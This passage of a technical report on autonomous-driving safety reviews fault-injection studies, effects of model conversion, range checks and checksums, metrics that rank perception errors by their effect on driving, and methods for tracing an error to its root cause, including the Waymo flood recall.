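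The paper's reported speed-up of 3,690 times is overstated. It compares the time to simulate every candidate in one scenario (615 days) with the time for only the selection step in all three scenarios. Simulating every candidate in all three would take 1,845 days, compared with 58 hours for selecting and simulating DriveFI's faults, so the speed-up is still about 760 times. The comparison with random injection is also uneven, because many of the random runs flipped GPU bits, while DriveFI forced whole variables to extreme values. Random draws from DriveFI's candidates would have caused hazards at a rate of at least about 1 in 640.

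Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, searched the network weights of openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, for pairs of bits that would change the planned path most when flipped. They then flipped those bits when the car was close to another vehicle or a lane boundary. In simulation, the car came too close to the vehicle ahead in 42 per cent of runs and left its lane in 76 per cent, compared with 0.5 and 1 per cent for random pairs.

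But the random pairs included only sign bits, so the experiment doesn't show how dangerous a random exponent flip is. The result also depends on the memory, because the usual error-correcting code would repair two flipped bits in different memory words and detect two in the same word. The 42 and 76 per cent figures therefore describe what chosen faults can do in memory without such protection, but don't measure how often those faults occur.

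### Broken sensors and late data

A small sensor misalignment can break a position requirement. If a sensor turns by 1 degree, an object 80 m away appears 1.4 m from its true position, which exceeds the 1.2 m limit in Hawkins's stop-sign example. Timing faults also shift an object's apparent position. If the software treats a lidar frame as 0.1 seconds newer than it is, a vehicle crossing at 15 m/s appears 1.5 m behind its true position. *FaultGene* (2026) injects misalignments, delays and processor bit flips into driving software running on physical computing hardware. It treats a delay beyond the perception model's tolerance as a dropped frame.

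Tian, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems*, tested how well Apollo's combination of camera and lidar tolerates such faults. They ran each scenario with and without the fault and counted a violation only if the fault-free run was safe. A genetic algorithm varied the fault's parameters to make the outcome worse. The table gives averages over ten repetitions.

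| Sensor fault | Violations per 100 scenarios |
|---|---|
| Lidar rotated | 95 |
| Lidar displaced | 91 |
| Lidar beams lost | 61 |
| Camera lens broken | 34 |
| Camera image blurred | 25 |
| Camera rotated | 0.6 |
| Camera displaced | 0.6 |

Apollo relies on lidar for distances, so fusion can correct a misaligned camera much better than a misaligned lidar. The figures do not measure the risk from a typical misalignment, because the search favoured harmful ones. The violations also include failing to reach the destination in time, so a car that noticed the fault and stopped safely at the roadside would count as a violation.

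Tian and colleagues then recreated a sample of the violations with a real car, using cardboard boxes as road users. On average, they reproduced 60 per cent of the cases with a partly covered camera lens, 82 per cent with a rotated lidar and 92 per cent with strong light directed at both sensors. They classify strong light, rain and mist as "passive faults". In this report, these are triggering conditions because the sensors are intact. Strong light is especially dangerous because it is a common cause that degrades camera and lidar together.

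### From the training computer to the car

Developers usually convert a trained network before installing it, often from 32-bit numbers to 8-bit integers, which need less memory and computing time. Conversion can change individual decisions while barely affecting average accuracy. In *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, Rane (2026) converted four image classifiers and a text classifier with four common tools. All 34 strict 32-bit conversions reproduced every decision of the original models. Among the 8-bit image classifiers, those whose accuracy stayed within one percentage point of the original still changed 2.4 to 4.1 per cent of decisions.

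In one case, converting ResNet-50 to an 8-bit version lowered its accuracy by only 0.15 points but changed about 320 of 7,854 decisions. The conversion corrected 102 mistakes and introduced 114, and the remaining changes replaced one wrong answer with another. The result also depends on the sample images that the converter uses to set its number ranges. Two 8-bit versions made with different samples disagreed on 3.4 per cent of images.

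Rane proposes checking a converted network on the 200 images where the original network's top two answers are closest. These images exposed all 40 image-classifier conversions that changed at least 0.5 per cent of decisions, while 200 random images exposed 95 per cent of them. A car team should also include images of rare road users, because the closest decisions aren't necessarily the ones where an error would be dangerous.

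Object detectors propose many overlapping boxes, keep the one with the highest score and delete its neighbours. In *Toward Reproducible Cross-Backend Compatibility for Deep Learning*, Li (2025) found that numerical differences of less than 0.00001 could change the order of the boxes and therefore the final detections. Sorting the boxes by a fixed rule solved this.

In the comparison between computing platforms, making the tolerance 1,000 times looser raised the pass rate only from 71 to 74 per cent, so most of the failures must have involved differences larger than even the looser tolerance. Li nevertheless attributes most of the mismatches to small numerical differences.

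Some of these may be bugs. *Embedded Bi-Temporal Building Damage Assessment for On-Board Data Reduction* (2026) describes a detector that lost 3.24 percentage points on its target computer. Reduced precision is probably not the cause, because related models lost much less even with 8-bit numbers. The researchers attribute the loss to an operation that only this model used and whose output differed from the original's. This diagnosis is plausible but unconfirmed, because they had not yet fixed the operation. *AIPC* (2026) warns that conversion tools can also rearrange the data and break the code that runs before or after the network.

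### Range checks and redundancy

A range check limits how far a corrupted value can spread. *A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction* (2020) records the highest and lowest values in each layer on a fifth of the training data, then clips any value outside that range. If a layer's values never exceeded 10 on that data, a corrupted value of 1.7 × 10³⁸ becomes 10.

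In six classifiers, clipping reduced the share of injected faults that caused silent errors from 14.9 to 0.4 per cent. In a steering model from Comma.ai, the share fell from 25.0 to 0.5 per cent. In NVIDIA's Dave model, it fell only from 20.4 to 7.4 per cent. Dave's last step converts its output to an angle with a function that is very sensitive to small deviations. Clipping added about 0.5 per cent to the computation and didn't reduce accuracy. The tests used only ten inputs per model and injected no faults into the last layer, which needs separate protection.

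Clipping can't correct a wrong value within the normal range, such as a 0.5 that has become almost zero. It also gives the car no warning unless the software reports that a value was clipped. *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Geissler, Qutub and colleagues, 2021) uses range checks both to detect faults and to limit their effects. An unfamiliar scene can also produce unusual values, so an alarm may not indicate a fault.

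Checksums can detect smaller errors. When a computer multiplies two matrices, the sum of all the numbers in the result should equal the dot product of the first matrix's column sums and the second matrix's row sums. If the two totals differ by more than rounding can explain, an error has occurred. *FT-Transformer* (2025) reports that, in simulations of common transformers, such checks add an overhead of 4.7 per cent for detection and 9.1 per cent for correction. *Custom Algorithm-based Fault Tolerance for Attention Layers in Transformers* (2025) reports that its checksum misses some faults that produce NaNs. A comparison such as "difference > 0.000001" is always false when the difference is NaN, so the software has to test for NaNs separately.

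Running the whole network on two computers and comparing the outputs detects most faults that affect only one of them, but takes about twice the computation. It misses a bug or a corrupted weight file that is present on both. A second network with a different task can help with these shared faults. In the tests by Jha and colleagues, deleting obstacles or lane markings from the software's representation of the road affected NVIDIA's stack less than it affected Apollo. They attribute this partly to a separate network that detects free road.

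### Telling a fault from a functional insufficiency

To tell whether a fault or a functional insufficiency made a detector miss a car, the team needs the raw sensor data, the software version and the hardware's error log from the time of the miss. It can then work through these checks:

1. Compare the weights in the car's memory with the released file, before a restart reloads them. A difference indicates corrupted memory or a faulty installation.
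2. Replay the recording several times on the same computer. If the miss disappears, a transient or timing fault is likely.
3. Replay it on another computer of the same type. If only the first one misses the car, its hardware is probably defective.
4. Run the original 32-bit network on the same recording. If it detects the car, compare the two versions layer by layer to find where they diverge.
5. If the original misses the car too, check the input for a crooked sensor, wrong time stamps or swapped colour channels. If the input is correct, the miss is probably a functional insufficiency.

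The second and fourth checks work only if the software gives identical results when nothing has changed. Rane first reran the original networks and confirmed that they reproduced their outputs bit for bit. Without that confirmation, a miss that disappears on replay might come from ordinary variation in the order of calculations.

A difference in the fourth check can come from a fault in the conversion, where an operation gives the wrong result, or from a performance insufficiency, where every operation works as specified but 8-bit numbers are too coarse. In one of Rane's examples, the original network gave "golden retriever" a probability of 14 per cent and "cocker spaniel" 12 per cent, and an 8-bit version reversed the order. A more precise conversion would restore the original order, but because the margin is only two percentage points, a slight change in the light might reverse it again.

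## Ranking observed errors by their effect on driving

Tests of a perception system can produce tens of thousands of errors, far more than a team can trace to a cause. Most are harmless, so engineers rank them by their effect on driving. Standard detection scores, such as average precision and recall (the share of real objects that the detector finds), don't provide this ranking. In an example from *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, they give equal weight to missing a parked car 50 m away in the next lane and missing a car 10 m ahead on a collision course.

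Tanaka, Minoda and colleagues (2025) showed in *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* that mean average precision can be a misleading measure of how errors affect driving. In nuPlan, they gave a planner the true positions of other road users, but shifted every object within 20 m by 0.6 m so that it appeared either nearer or farther away. Mean average precision fell from 100 to about 83 in both cases. The planner's closed-loop score rose slightly, from 0.93 to 0.94, when objects appeared nearer, but fell to 0.86 when they appeared farther away.

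Engineers can instead rank errors by how close an object is to the car and how soon the two could collide, by how much the error changes the planner's output, or by how hard the car would have to brake or steer to avoid a collision.

### Distance and time to collision

An object criticality model gives each object a weight from 0 to 1. Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2022), in *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective*, calculate three scores, each of the form max(0, 1 − x²/X²). For the first score (κ_d), x is the object's present distance. For the second (κ_r), it is the closest distance at which the object will pass if both keep their velocities, and for the third (κ_t), the time until then. X is a cut-off that the team chooses. The weight is

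κ = 1 − (1 − κ_d)(1 − κ_r)(1 − κ_t).

Suppose the automated car travels at 10 m/s and the cut-offs are 40 m, 10 m and 4 s. A stopped car 20 m ahead in its path has a weight of 1. A car parked 36 m away, which the automated car will pass at a distance of 9 m, has scores of 0.19, 0.19 and 0.24, which combine to a weight of 0.50. If the detector misses only one of these cars, its ordinary recall is 0.5 whichever it misses, but its weighted recall is 0.67 if it misses the parked car and 0.33 if it misses the one in the automated car's path.

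The order is right, but half the weight seems far too much for a car 9 m from the path. The formula also gives a weight of 1 to anything on an exact collision course, whether the collision is one second away or ten.

The cut-offs can change which detector looks best. Ceccarelli and Montecchi compared nine detectors on the nuScenes recordings with 1,500 combinations of cut-offs. When a detection had to lie within 0.5 m of the true position, the detectors' ranking differed from their ranking by average precision in 567 combinations. When the limit was 4 m, it differed in 1,425.

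The model gives some dangerous misses zero weight. If two cars travel at exactly the same velocity, the time to closest approach is undefined, and the model sets κ_r and κ_t to zero. With a distance cut-off of 25 m, a missed car 30 m ahead on a motorway then has a weight of zero. If both cars are travelling at 25 m/s and the front one brakes at 6 m/s², an automated car that hasn't detected it hits it 3.2 seconds later, at a closing speed of 19 m/s. The fallback values understate the danger in this case, although the paper calls them conservative.

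### Changes in the planner's output

A planner already determines which objects matter for the next few seconds, so a team can run it with and without an error and compare the results. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, introduced the measure that later work builds on, the planning KL-divergence (PKL). They trained a neural planner to predict where the car will be over the next 4 seconds, as probabilities on a grid. For each time step, PKL compares the probabilities p that the planner gives with the true objects and the probabilities q that it gives with the detected ones:

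PKL = Σ p · log(p/q), summed over all grid cells and time steps.

For simplicity, suppose there is one time step and the car can only continue or stop. Given the true objects, the planner assigns continuing a probability of 0.9. If a phantom car ahead reduces this probability to 0.1, PKL is 1.76. If a missed parked car reduces the probability from 0.9 to 0.88, PKL is 0.002.

To rank missed objects, Philion and colleagues removed one object at a time from the ground-truth list and recalculated PKL. They also inserted false objects at many positions and found that the most harmful ones were mostly on the car's likely path. In a survey on 75 scenes where PKL and the standard nuScenes score differed on which errors were more dangerous, 79 per cent of responses matched the PKL ranking. Some comments suggested that some participants had not understood the task.

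PKL measures how much the plan changes, which is as poor a guide to danger as distance from a recorded path. In *Transcendental Idealism of Planner*, Li and Yang (2023) give the example of a car that makes a large, harmless detour around a phantom cone, while a slight detour elsewhere makes it hit a real one. Their alternative uses the planner's own costs. Suppose the planner assigns a cost of 10 to hitting a cone and 5 to braking hard, and the detector places a cone in the car's path when it is actually safely beside it. The planner then calculates a cost of 10 for driving on, when the true cost is 0, so the car brakes and incurs an unnecessary cost of 5. This approach requires a planner with explicit costs, which many learned planners lack.

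PKL also depends on its planner's inputs. *The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics* (2020) points out that the planner receives no route, so at an intersection it may be unable to determine whether to turn left or right. PKL could then rank an error too low if the error matters only for a left turn.

Tuning a detector to reduce PKL may make it less safe. In *Object criticality for safer navigation* (2024), Ceccarelli and Montecchi kept every detection with a high criticality weight, however low the detector's confidence. This worsened one detector's average PKL from 79.0 to 81.4, because the planner had to react to more objects that weren't there. But in one scene it restored a bus that the detector had found and then discarded for low confidence. They conclude that PKL can't substitute for a measure of safety. Their test covered only ten recordings of 20 seconds each.

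Tanaka and colleagues propose planning-aware average precision, which scores detections without running a planner. It counts a detection as wrong if the object's nearest surface appears more than 0.5 m farther away than it is, since planners commonly leave a margin of about that size. It also compares the corners of the detected and true boxes instead of their centres, so a wrong angle matters more for a lorry than for a bicycle. In the test with objects shifted by 0.6 m, the score was 77 when nearby objects appeared too near and 25 when they appeared too far away, which matches the direction of the planner's results. The score also fell to 25 when objects beyond 20 m appeared too far away, although the planner's score hardly changed.

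The metric excludes occluded objects on the grounds that they often have little effect on planning. A safety team should include them, since they can be people, such as a pedestrian behind a parked car or the police officer whom crossing traffic hid from the Waymo car.

Whether planner-based scores predict collisions better than ordinary ones is doubtful. Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023), in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, connected 16 lidar detectors to the same learned planner and drove them through the CARLA simulator. They then checked how closely each score followed the number of collisions:

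| Score | Correlation with number of collisions |
|---|---|
| Average precision, weighted towards nearby objects | 0.96 |
| nuScenes detection score | 0.91 |
| Average precision | 0.90 |
| Average change in the planned path | 0.77 |
| Change in the path's end point | 0.65 |

Schreier and colleagues did not test PKL, and they used only one planner. Their result concerns the ranking of whole detectors, so a change in the planned path could still be useful for ranking single errors. But it shows that including a planner doesn't by itself make a measure better. Metrics for other parts of the driving stack have similar problems. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) finds a mismatch between the usual distance errors of trajectory predictors and the predictors' effect on planning. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar, 2025) finds that open-loop scores of driving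 policies predict closed-loop results even less well than earlier studies had reported.

### Braking and steering effort

In March 2026, Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues published effort metrics that express each error as a physical quantity. The metrics use different quantities for phantoms and missed objects, because a phantom causes unnecessary braking and a missed object leaves too little time to brake.

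Both calculations start from the constant braking that would just prevent a collision:

a = Δv² / (2G) − a_o.

Here Δv is the closing speed and G is the remaining gap, both at the end of the car's response delay. The object's acceleration is a_o, which is negative if the object is braking and zero for a phantom. The formula overstates the necessary braking if a car ahead is braking and would stop first.

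**Maximum deceleration rate (MDR)** applies to missed objects. It is the highest value of *a* in any frame where the object is missed, capped at 10 m/s², which is roughly what tyres can achieve on a dry road.

**False speed reduction (FSR)** applies to phantoms. It is the average braking that a phantom requires, multiplied by the duration of that braking. A phantom that requires 1.46 m/s² for 12 seconds has an FSR of 17.5 m/s, while one that requires 6.4 m/s² for 1.5 seconds has an FSR of 9.6 m/s.

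**Lateral evasion acceleration (LEA)** applies to both and measures the steering needed to avoid the object:

LEA = 2Δy / T²,

where Δy is how far the car must move sideways and T is the time between the end of the response delay and the predicted collision. The calculation compares passing on the left and on the right, and takes the easier side. With two cars 1.8 m wide and a safety margin of 0.5 m, their centres must end up 2.3 m apart.

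Suppose a car travelling at 15 m/s takes 0.3 s to respond after its detector first reports a stopped car directly ahead, at one of three distances. The moving car covers 4.5 m during that delay. If the detector reports the stopped car at 30 m, 25.5 m remain, so the moving car must brake at 15² / (2 × 25.5) = 4.4 m/s² to stop in time.

| Distance at first detection | Braking needed | Sideways acceleration needed |
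|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 4.4 m/s² | 1.6 m/s² |
| 20 m | 7.3 m/s² | 4.3 m/s² |
| 12 m | 15 m/s² | 18 m/s² |

The last column assumes that the car keeps its speed until it reaches the stopped car. At 12 m, neither manoeuvre is possible. Even braking at 10 m/s², the car hits the stopped car at about 31 km/h.

These figures are based on the free gap between the cars, but Kaul and colleagues measure the distance to the object's centre. If two cars 4.5 m long have centres 20 m apart, their bumpers are only 15.5 m apart, and the necessary braking is 10.2 m/s² instead of 7.3. A team that adopts the formula should subtract half the length of each vehicle from the measured distance.

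FSR can overstate how much speed a car would lose to a phantom, because it averages braking only over the frames that require it, then multiplies by the phantom's whole duration. If a phantom lasts 10 seconds and requires braking of 2 m/s² in a single half-second frame, its FSR is 20 m/s, though the car would lose only about 1 m/s. The highest FSR in the results is 200 m/s, or 720 km/h. It is safer to add up the speed lost in each frame.

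### Results on nuScenes and Argoverse 2

Before calculating effort, Kaul and colleagues use a reachability filter to discard errors that could not lead to a collision. For each vehicle, the filter calculates the area it could reach at each moment over the next 5 seconds, assuming up to 2 m/s² of acceleration, 3 m/s² of braking and 2 m/s² sideways. If the car's area and the object's area overlap at any time, the error stays in the ranking. The filter doesn't use lanes or road boundaries.

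They then sort the errors by severity:

| | Safe | Moderate | Critical | Imminent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDR (m/s²) | below 2 | 2–4 | 4–6 | above 6 |
| FSR (m/s) | below 1 | 1–2.5 | 2.5–5 | above 5 |
| LEA (m/s²) | below 1 | 1–2 | 2–4 | above 4 |

They tested three combinations of detector and tracker on nuScenes and Argoverse 2, another public set of driving recordings. The next table gives their results for cars on nuScenes. Each miss or phantom counts once, no matter how many frames it lasts, and "critical" includes imminent errors.

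| Perception system | Missed cars (critical) | Phantom cars (critical) | Total FSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megvii with AB3DMOT | 3,252 (696) | 36,239 (4,816) | 60,242 m/s |
| CenterPoint | 3,554 (764) | 40,172 (3,468) | 39,955 m/s |
| BEVFusion | 3,865 (919) | 3,440 (454) | 4,723 m/s |

AB3DMOT produced fewer phantoms than CenterPoint, but its phantoms required more total braking. The order was reversed on Argoverse 2, so one dataset isn't enough to choose between the two.

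Kaul and colleagues report that 65 to 93 per cent of errors fell below their thresholds. In their detailed counts for phantoms on Argoverse 2, the share below the critical limit was higher, at about 98 to over 99 per cent. The tests covered cars and lorries but not pedestrians.

Most of the errors that the filter labels critical are false alarms. About 90 per cent of the critical missed cars on nuScenes were outside the automated car's path, typically more than 20 m to the side. The filter labels them critical because it allows sideways acceleration of up to 2 m/s². After 5 seconds, each vehicle's area extends 0.9 + ½ × 2 × 5² ≈ 26 m to either side, so two vehicles side by side can count as a possible collision when they are 52 m apart. The filter kept 98 per cent of all missed objects.

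A stricter filter, which moves each vehicle's outline along a single predicted path, kept only 2 per cent, reducing the number of critical missed cars and lorries across the three systems from 2,946 to 47. A team could review 47 cases in a day, but this filter can discard a missed car in the next lane that is about to cut in. A filter that uses the map to find where vehicles could plausibly go would be a sensible compromise, and the effort formulas would not need to change.

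LEA can also make an error look less serious than it is. In one scene, the detector missed a vehicle in the car's own lane for 38 frames. MDR reached its limit of 10 m/s², but LEA was only about 0.5 m/s², which suggests that a gentle lane change would have been enough. However, the lane change would have worked only if the next lane was free, which the formula doesn't take into account.

### A ranking holds only for the planner used

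Better perception can worsen the planner's decisions. Hoang and Ho (2026), in *The Decision Value of Perception Compute*, ran the same detector on low- and high-resolution images and compared the resulting decisions frame by frame. With a simple braking controller on 3,376 nuScenes frames, the higher resolution changed the quality of the decision in only 273 frames, and made it worse in 40 per cent of those. Across all the datasets and planners they tested, the share of changed decisions that got worse ranged from 34 to 62 per cent.

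Higher resolution helps the detector find more real objects but also produces new phantom objects. In a version of the braking test that corrected the positions of real objects, the controller reacted to a new phantom in 76 per cent of the worsened frames. On the full set of 850 nuScenes scenes, however, most of the harm came from braking too little.

Hoang and Ho also gave the same detections to two published planners in 1,440 traffic situations from nuPlan. The change of resolution affected the safety result in 45 situations for PDM-Closed, but in only five for IDM, a car-following formula. In another comparison, 79 frames changed the results of two driving systems, and in 40 of them one system did better and the other worse. If the more harmful of two errors for one planner is the less harmful for another, a single ranking can't be correct for both planners.

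PKL illustrates the problem. Hoang and Ho used it to choose which fifth of the nuScenes frames to process at high resolution, then measured how much of the greatest possible improvement this achieved. It achieved 87 per cent when judged by the output of PKL's own planner, compared with 12 per cent for a random choice. It achieved only 36 per cent when the same planner was judged against the path the recorded car actually took (6 per cent for a random choice), and 24 per cent for the braking controller (12 per cent for a random choice).

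A team should therefore record the planner version with every ranking and recalculate the ranking when the planner changes, as with the detector's requirements. Pham Cong and colleagues developed a method that finds the regions where a missed object would change a planner's action. In five of six comparisons, they obtained the highest precision when they calculated these regions for the planner in use.

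Even a ranking from the right planner covers only one decision at a time. Hoang and Ho continued some nuPlan scenes in closed-loop simulation to see whether a better single decision led to a safer drive. In the 70 cases where the safety result changed, the better decision led to the safer drive in 57 per cent, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance. The errors at the top of a list therefore need a closed-loop test before a team spends weeks investigating their causes.

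Effort metrics don't depend on a planner, so they can identify errors that don't affect the current planner but may affect the next one. A team can investigate any error that ranks high in either ranking. For an end-to-end model without an object list, effort may be the more practical of the two, but the team first needs an output that shows which objects the model missed.

### How thresholds hide dangerous errors

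MDR can classify a fatal miss as safe because it uses the recorded car's actual speed and position. Suppose a human driver approaches a stopped car at 15 m/s, begins to brake gently 65 m away and stops 5 m behind it. The detector never reports the stopped car. In each frame, the formula gives the braking the recorded car still needs, which never exceeds 1.9 m/s² because the driver is already braking. The miss therefore counts as safe, but an automated car that relied on this detector would hit the stopped car at 15 m/s.

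Something similar may have happened in one of Kaul and colleagues' examples. BEVFusion missed a vehicle in the car's lane for about 16 seconds while both vehicles slowed to a stop, and MDR reached only 2.4 m/s², a moderate value. To avoid this problem, the team can calculate how much braking the car would need once the detector reports the object, assuming the car keeps its speed throughout the miss.

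A fixed threshold also doesn't account for changes in the road surface. An error that requires braking at 3 m/s² is moderate by the table above, but a car that can manage only 2 m/s² on a wet road would crash. As with the limit on missed frames, the team should set the threshold for the worst conditions, as a fraction of the available braking.

An error's rank also depends on how the software counts errors. A phantom that lasts 10 seconds and requires a deceleration of 0.4 m/s² has an FSR of 4 m/s, which is critical. If the tracker gives the phantom a new identity every 2 seconds, the software counts five errors of 0.8 m/s each, all in the safe class. The team should join phantoms that reappear in the same place before applying a threshold.

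No list of such corrections will be complete, so the team should also review a random sample of the errors below the threshold. On nuScenes, BEVFusion missed about 2,900 cars in errors that scored below the critical limit. If engineers examine 300 of these misses and find none dangerous, the 2,900 could still include almost 30 dangerous ones, by the same 95 per cent calculation used for test encounters. If they find one, they should work out why it scored so low and correct the ranking before using it again.

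## Finding the cause of an error

A ranking shows which errors matter most, but a team can't fix an error until it knows the cause. In the low-sun example, the detector may miss the stopped car because the training data contain too few images with the sun behind a vehicle, in which case adding more may help. But if glare saturates the camera so that the car leaves no trace in the image, more training images won't help, and the vehicle needs another sensor or a lower speed. Finding the causes of errors is one of the main aims of safety analysis under ISO/PAS 8800, according to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*.

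A team can narrow down the cause in five steps:

1. Reproduce the error with the same recording and software, and rule out a hardware or software fault.
2. Replace each stage's output with a correct one to find the stage that fails.
3. Change one feature of the scene at a time to find the triggering condition.
4. Check the training data for wrong labels and missing conditions.
5. Retrain with and without the suspected data.

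If the error appears in only some runs, the team should count how often it occurs in at least 20 runs, because the later steps compare these counts.

### Classes of root cause

*A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) uses the same chain from root cause to AI error as the earlier examples and extends it to what happens after the error. A safety-related failure follows only if later processing, such as a plausibility check or a comparison with another sensor, doesn't compensate for the wrong output. An analyst therefore has to explain both why the model made the error and why later processing didn't compensate for it. The paper leaves out faults in the hardware and software that run the model.

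*Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023) traces insufficiencies to the task and its input space, the data, or the model. A finer division makes it easier to decide what to test:

| Root cause | Example with the stopped car in low sun | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete specification | The requirement covers only the last 40 m | The detector meets its requirement and the car still crashes |
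| Missing data | Few training images have the sun behind a vehicle | Adding such images and retraining reduces the misses |
| Wrong labels | Labellers skipped cars they could barely see | A second labelling finds many more cars |
| Model capacity or training objective | The network is too small, or training gives rare misses too little weight | The detector misses such cars even in its own, correctly labelled training images |
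| Sensor limits | Glare saturates the pixels | The raw image contains no contrast where the car stands |
| Deployment | The camera sits lower than the one that recorded the training data | The same network finds the car in images from the original position |

Comparing error rates on training images and new images helps to separate problems with the model from problems with the data. If the detector misses 15 per cent of low-sun cars in its training images and 17 per cent in new ones, it has not learned the task even where it had examples. If the figures are 1 and 17 per cent, it has learned its examples but does not generalise from them, either because the examples are too few or too alike, or because the network has fitted irrelevant details.

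The type of error alone doesn't identify the cause. In Burton's analysis of a pedestrian detector, the detector can miss a pedestrian because it is sensitive to tiny changes in the image, and he suggests training it on deliberately altered images. It can also miss a pedestrian because the specification is incomplete, and for this he suggests a more balanced training set and a comparison with other sensors. The detector can report a pedestrian who isn't there because of a misleading correlation in the training data or a change in the environment since training.

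For wrong classifications with unreliable confidence values, Burton lists temperature scaling as a repair. This method divides the network's raw scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities. It changes the confidence values but not the predicted class, so it helps only if a later component reacts to low confidence. For example, if two classes have scores of 3 and 1, their probabilities are 88 and 12 per cent. Dividing the scores by 2 changes the probabilities to 73 and 27 per cent, but the first class is still the more probable one.

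### Locating the failing stage

Suppose a van hides a cyclist for 1.5 seconds, and an automated car turns across the cyclist's path and hits the cyclist in all 20 simulated runs. The team repeats the runs, each time replacing one component's output with a correct one and letting the rest of the stack run as usual:

| Corrected output | Collisions in 20 runs |
|---|---|
| None | 20 |
| Detector | 18 |
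| Tracker | 3 |
| Prediction | 0 |

Correct detections prevent only two collisions, because no detector can report a cyclist behind a van. Correct tracker output, which keeps the hidden cyclist on the list, prevents 17. The main problem is therefore that the tracker drops the cyclist too soon. The last three collisions are prevented only when the prediction is also correct, so the prediction component needs attention too.

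The corrected output should contain only what the component could have derived from its inputs. A simulator's object list includes people behind walls whom no sensor has ever detected. If the team passes that list to the planner, the collision may disappear, and the team will then blame the tracker for missing people that no tracker could have found.

Testing the planner with perfect detector outputs can also hide a problem in the planner. Suppose the requirement allows position errors of up to 0.5 m, but the planner leaves a margin of only 0.4 m. With true positions the car does not crash, so the detector appears to be the cause even though it met its requirement. The team should therefore repeat the test with the largest errors the requirement allows. If the car still crashes, the planner or the requirement has to change.

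A planner has no single correct output, so the team can replace its output with a simple safe plan, such as steady braking from the moment the object appears in the planner's input. If this prevents the collision, an acceptable plan was available and the planner did not produce it.

Waymo's flood recall of May 2026 shows why a team should locate the failing stage before it collects any training data. On 20 April, an unoccupied robotaxi in San Antonio reached a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. It slowed but drove in, and the flood swept it away, as The Washington Times (2026) reported. Nobody was hurt. Waymo tightened its weather restrictions and changed its maps the same day, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026). The recall covers 3,791 cars. When NHTSA (2026) acknowledged it, the agency said the permanent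 remedy was still being developed.

NHTSA's defect description concerns cars that had already detected the flooded lane. A complete failure to detect water therefore doesn't explain the behaviour, and training the detector to recognise more floods would probably not be enough to correct it.

Perception may still have contributed if the car recognised the water too late or underestimated its depth. At 40 mph (17.9 m/s), with a response time of 0.5 seconds and braking at 3 m/s², a car needs about 62 m to stop. If it first recognises the flood at 40 m, it enters the water at 11.5 m/s, or 26 mph. To an outside observer, this looks the same as a car following a plan to slow down and drive through. The planner might also avoid stopping on fast roads because of the traffic behind. Another possibility is that the requirements never specified when the car must stop for water.

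The team could use stage replacement to tell these explanations apart, giving the planner the flood's true extent and depth from the moment the sensors could first have measured them. If the car then stops, the problem is in perception. If it slows and drives in anyway, the problem is in the planner or its requirements.

### Correlation and cause

Once the team knows which stage fails, it can look for the conditions that trigger the failure. A search for weak groups in the test data gives candidates, but a group can have a high miss rate for reasons unrelated to the attribute that defines it. In the following invented results, a detector misses 10.4 per cent of people in dark clothing and 4.4 per cent of people in light clothing:

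| Clothing | Missed in daylight | Missed at night | Missed overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark | 6 of 300 (2%) | 98 of 700 (14%) | 10.4% |
| Light | 16 of 800 (2%) | 28 of 200 (14%) | 4.4% |

The detector has trouble at night, and most of the people in dark clothing appear in night images. The clothing itself makes no difference here, so collecting daytime pictures of people in dark coats would not improve the detector.

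The team can correct for this by calculating what would happen if everyone wore dark clothing and the lighting stayed as it is. Of the 2,000 people, 55 per cent appear in daylight and 45 per cent at night, so the expected miss rate is

0.55 × 2% + 0.45 × 14% = 7.4%.

The same calculation for light clothing also gives 7.4 per cent, so the apparent effect of clothing disappears. However, the correction works only for conditions the team has recorded. If the people in dark clothing stood farther away and nobody recorded the distance, dark clothing would still appear to make them harder to detect.

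Correcting for the wrong variable can hide a real cause. Suppose dark clothing does cause misses, because it reduces the contrast between a person and the road. If the team compares only people with equal contrast, clothing will seem harmless. To decide what to correct for, the team needs a causal model, a diagram whose arrows show which conditions influence which others. In *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) recommend such models of both the environment and the system, partly to support testing, though they expect some uncertainty to remain because both are complex. In *Structural Causal World Models for Safety Assurance of AI-based Autonomy*, Zou, Stefanakos and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2026) propose a version that software can check. With either kind of model, a missing arrow can lead to a wrong conclusion.

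If traffic cones and warning signs always appear together in recordings of construction sites, comparing the recorded sites can't show which of them a planner relies on. A counterfactual test avoids much of this difficulty by changing one feature and keeping the rest of the scene the same. The Fail2Drive experiments altered construction sites in this way and showed that PlanT 2.0 relied on the cones and TF++ on the warning sign.

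Such a test identifies the triggering condition, which may not be the root cause. PlanT's dependence on cones probably comes from training on sites that all had them, but the team would have to retrain it on sites without cones to confirm this. As with edited clothing, the team also needs a control for the effect of the editing.

### Checking the dataset

ISO/PAS 8800 requires a safety analysis of the datasets as well as the model. Hawkins summarises the purpose of the dataset analysis as finding possible insufficiencies in the data, their root causes and their potential to violate a safety requirement. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) recommends HAZOP and STPA for writing the data requirements and designing the dataset, and FMEA and fault trees for design, collection and labelling. A fault tree is suited to finding the cause of a known error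 because it starts from the error and works back to possible causes. For a missed pedestrian, one branch might lead to a lack of night images and another to labels that leave out half-hidden people.

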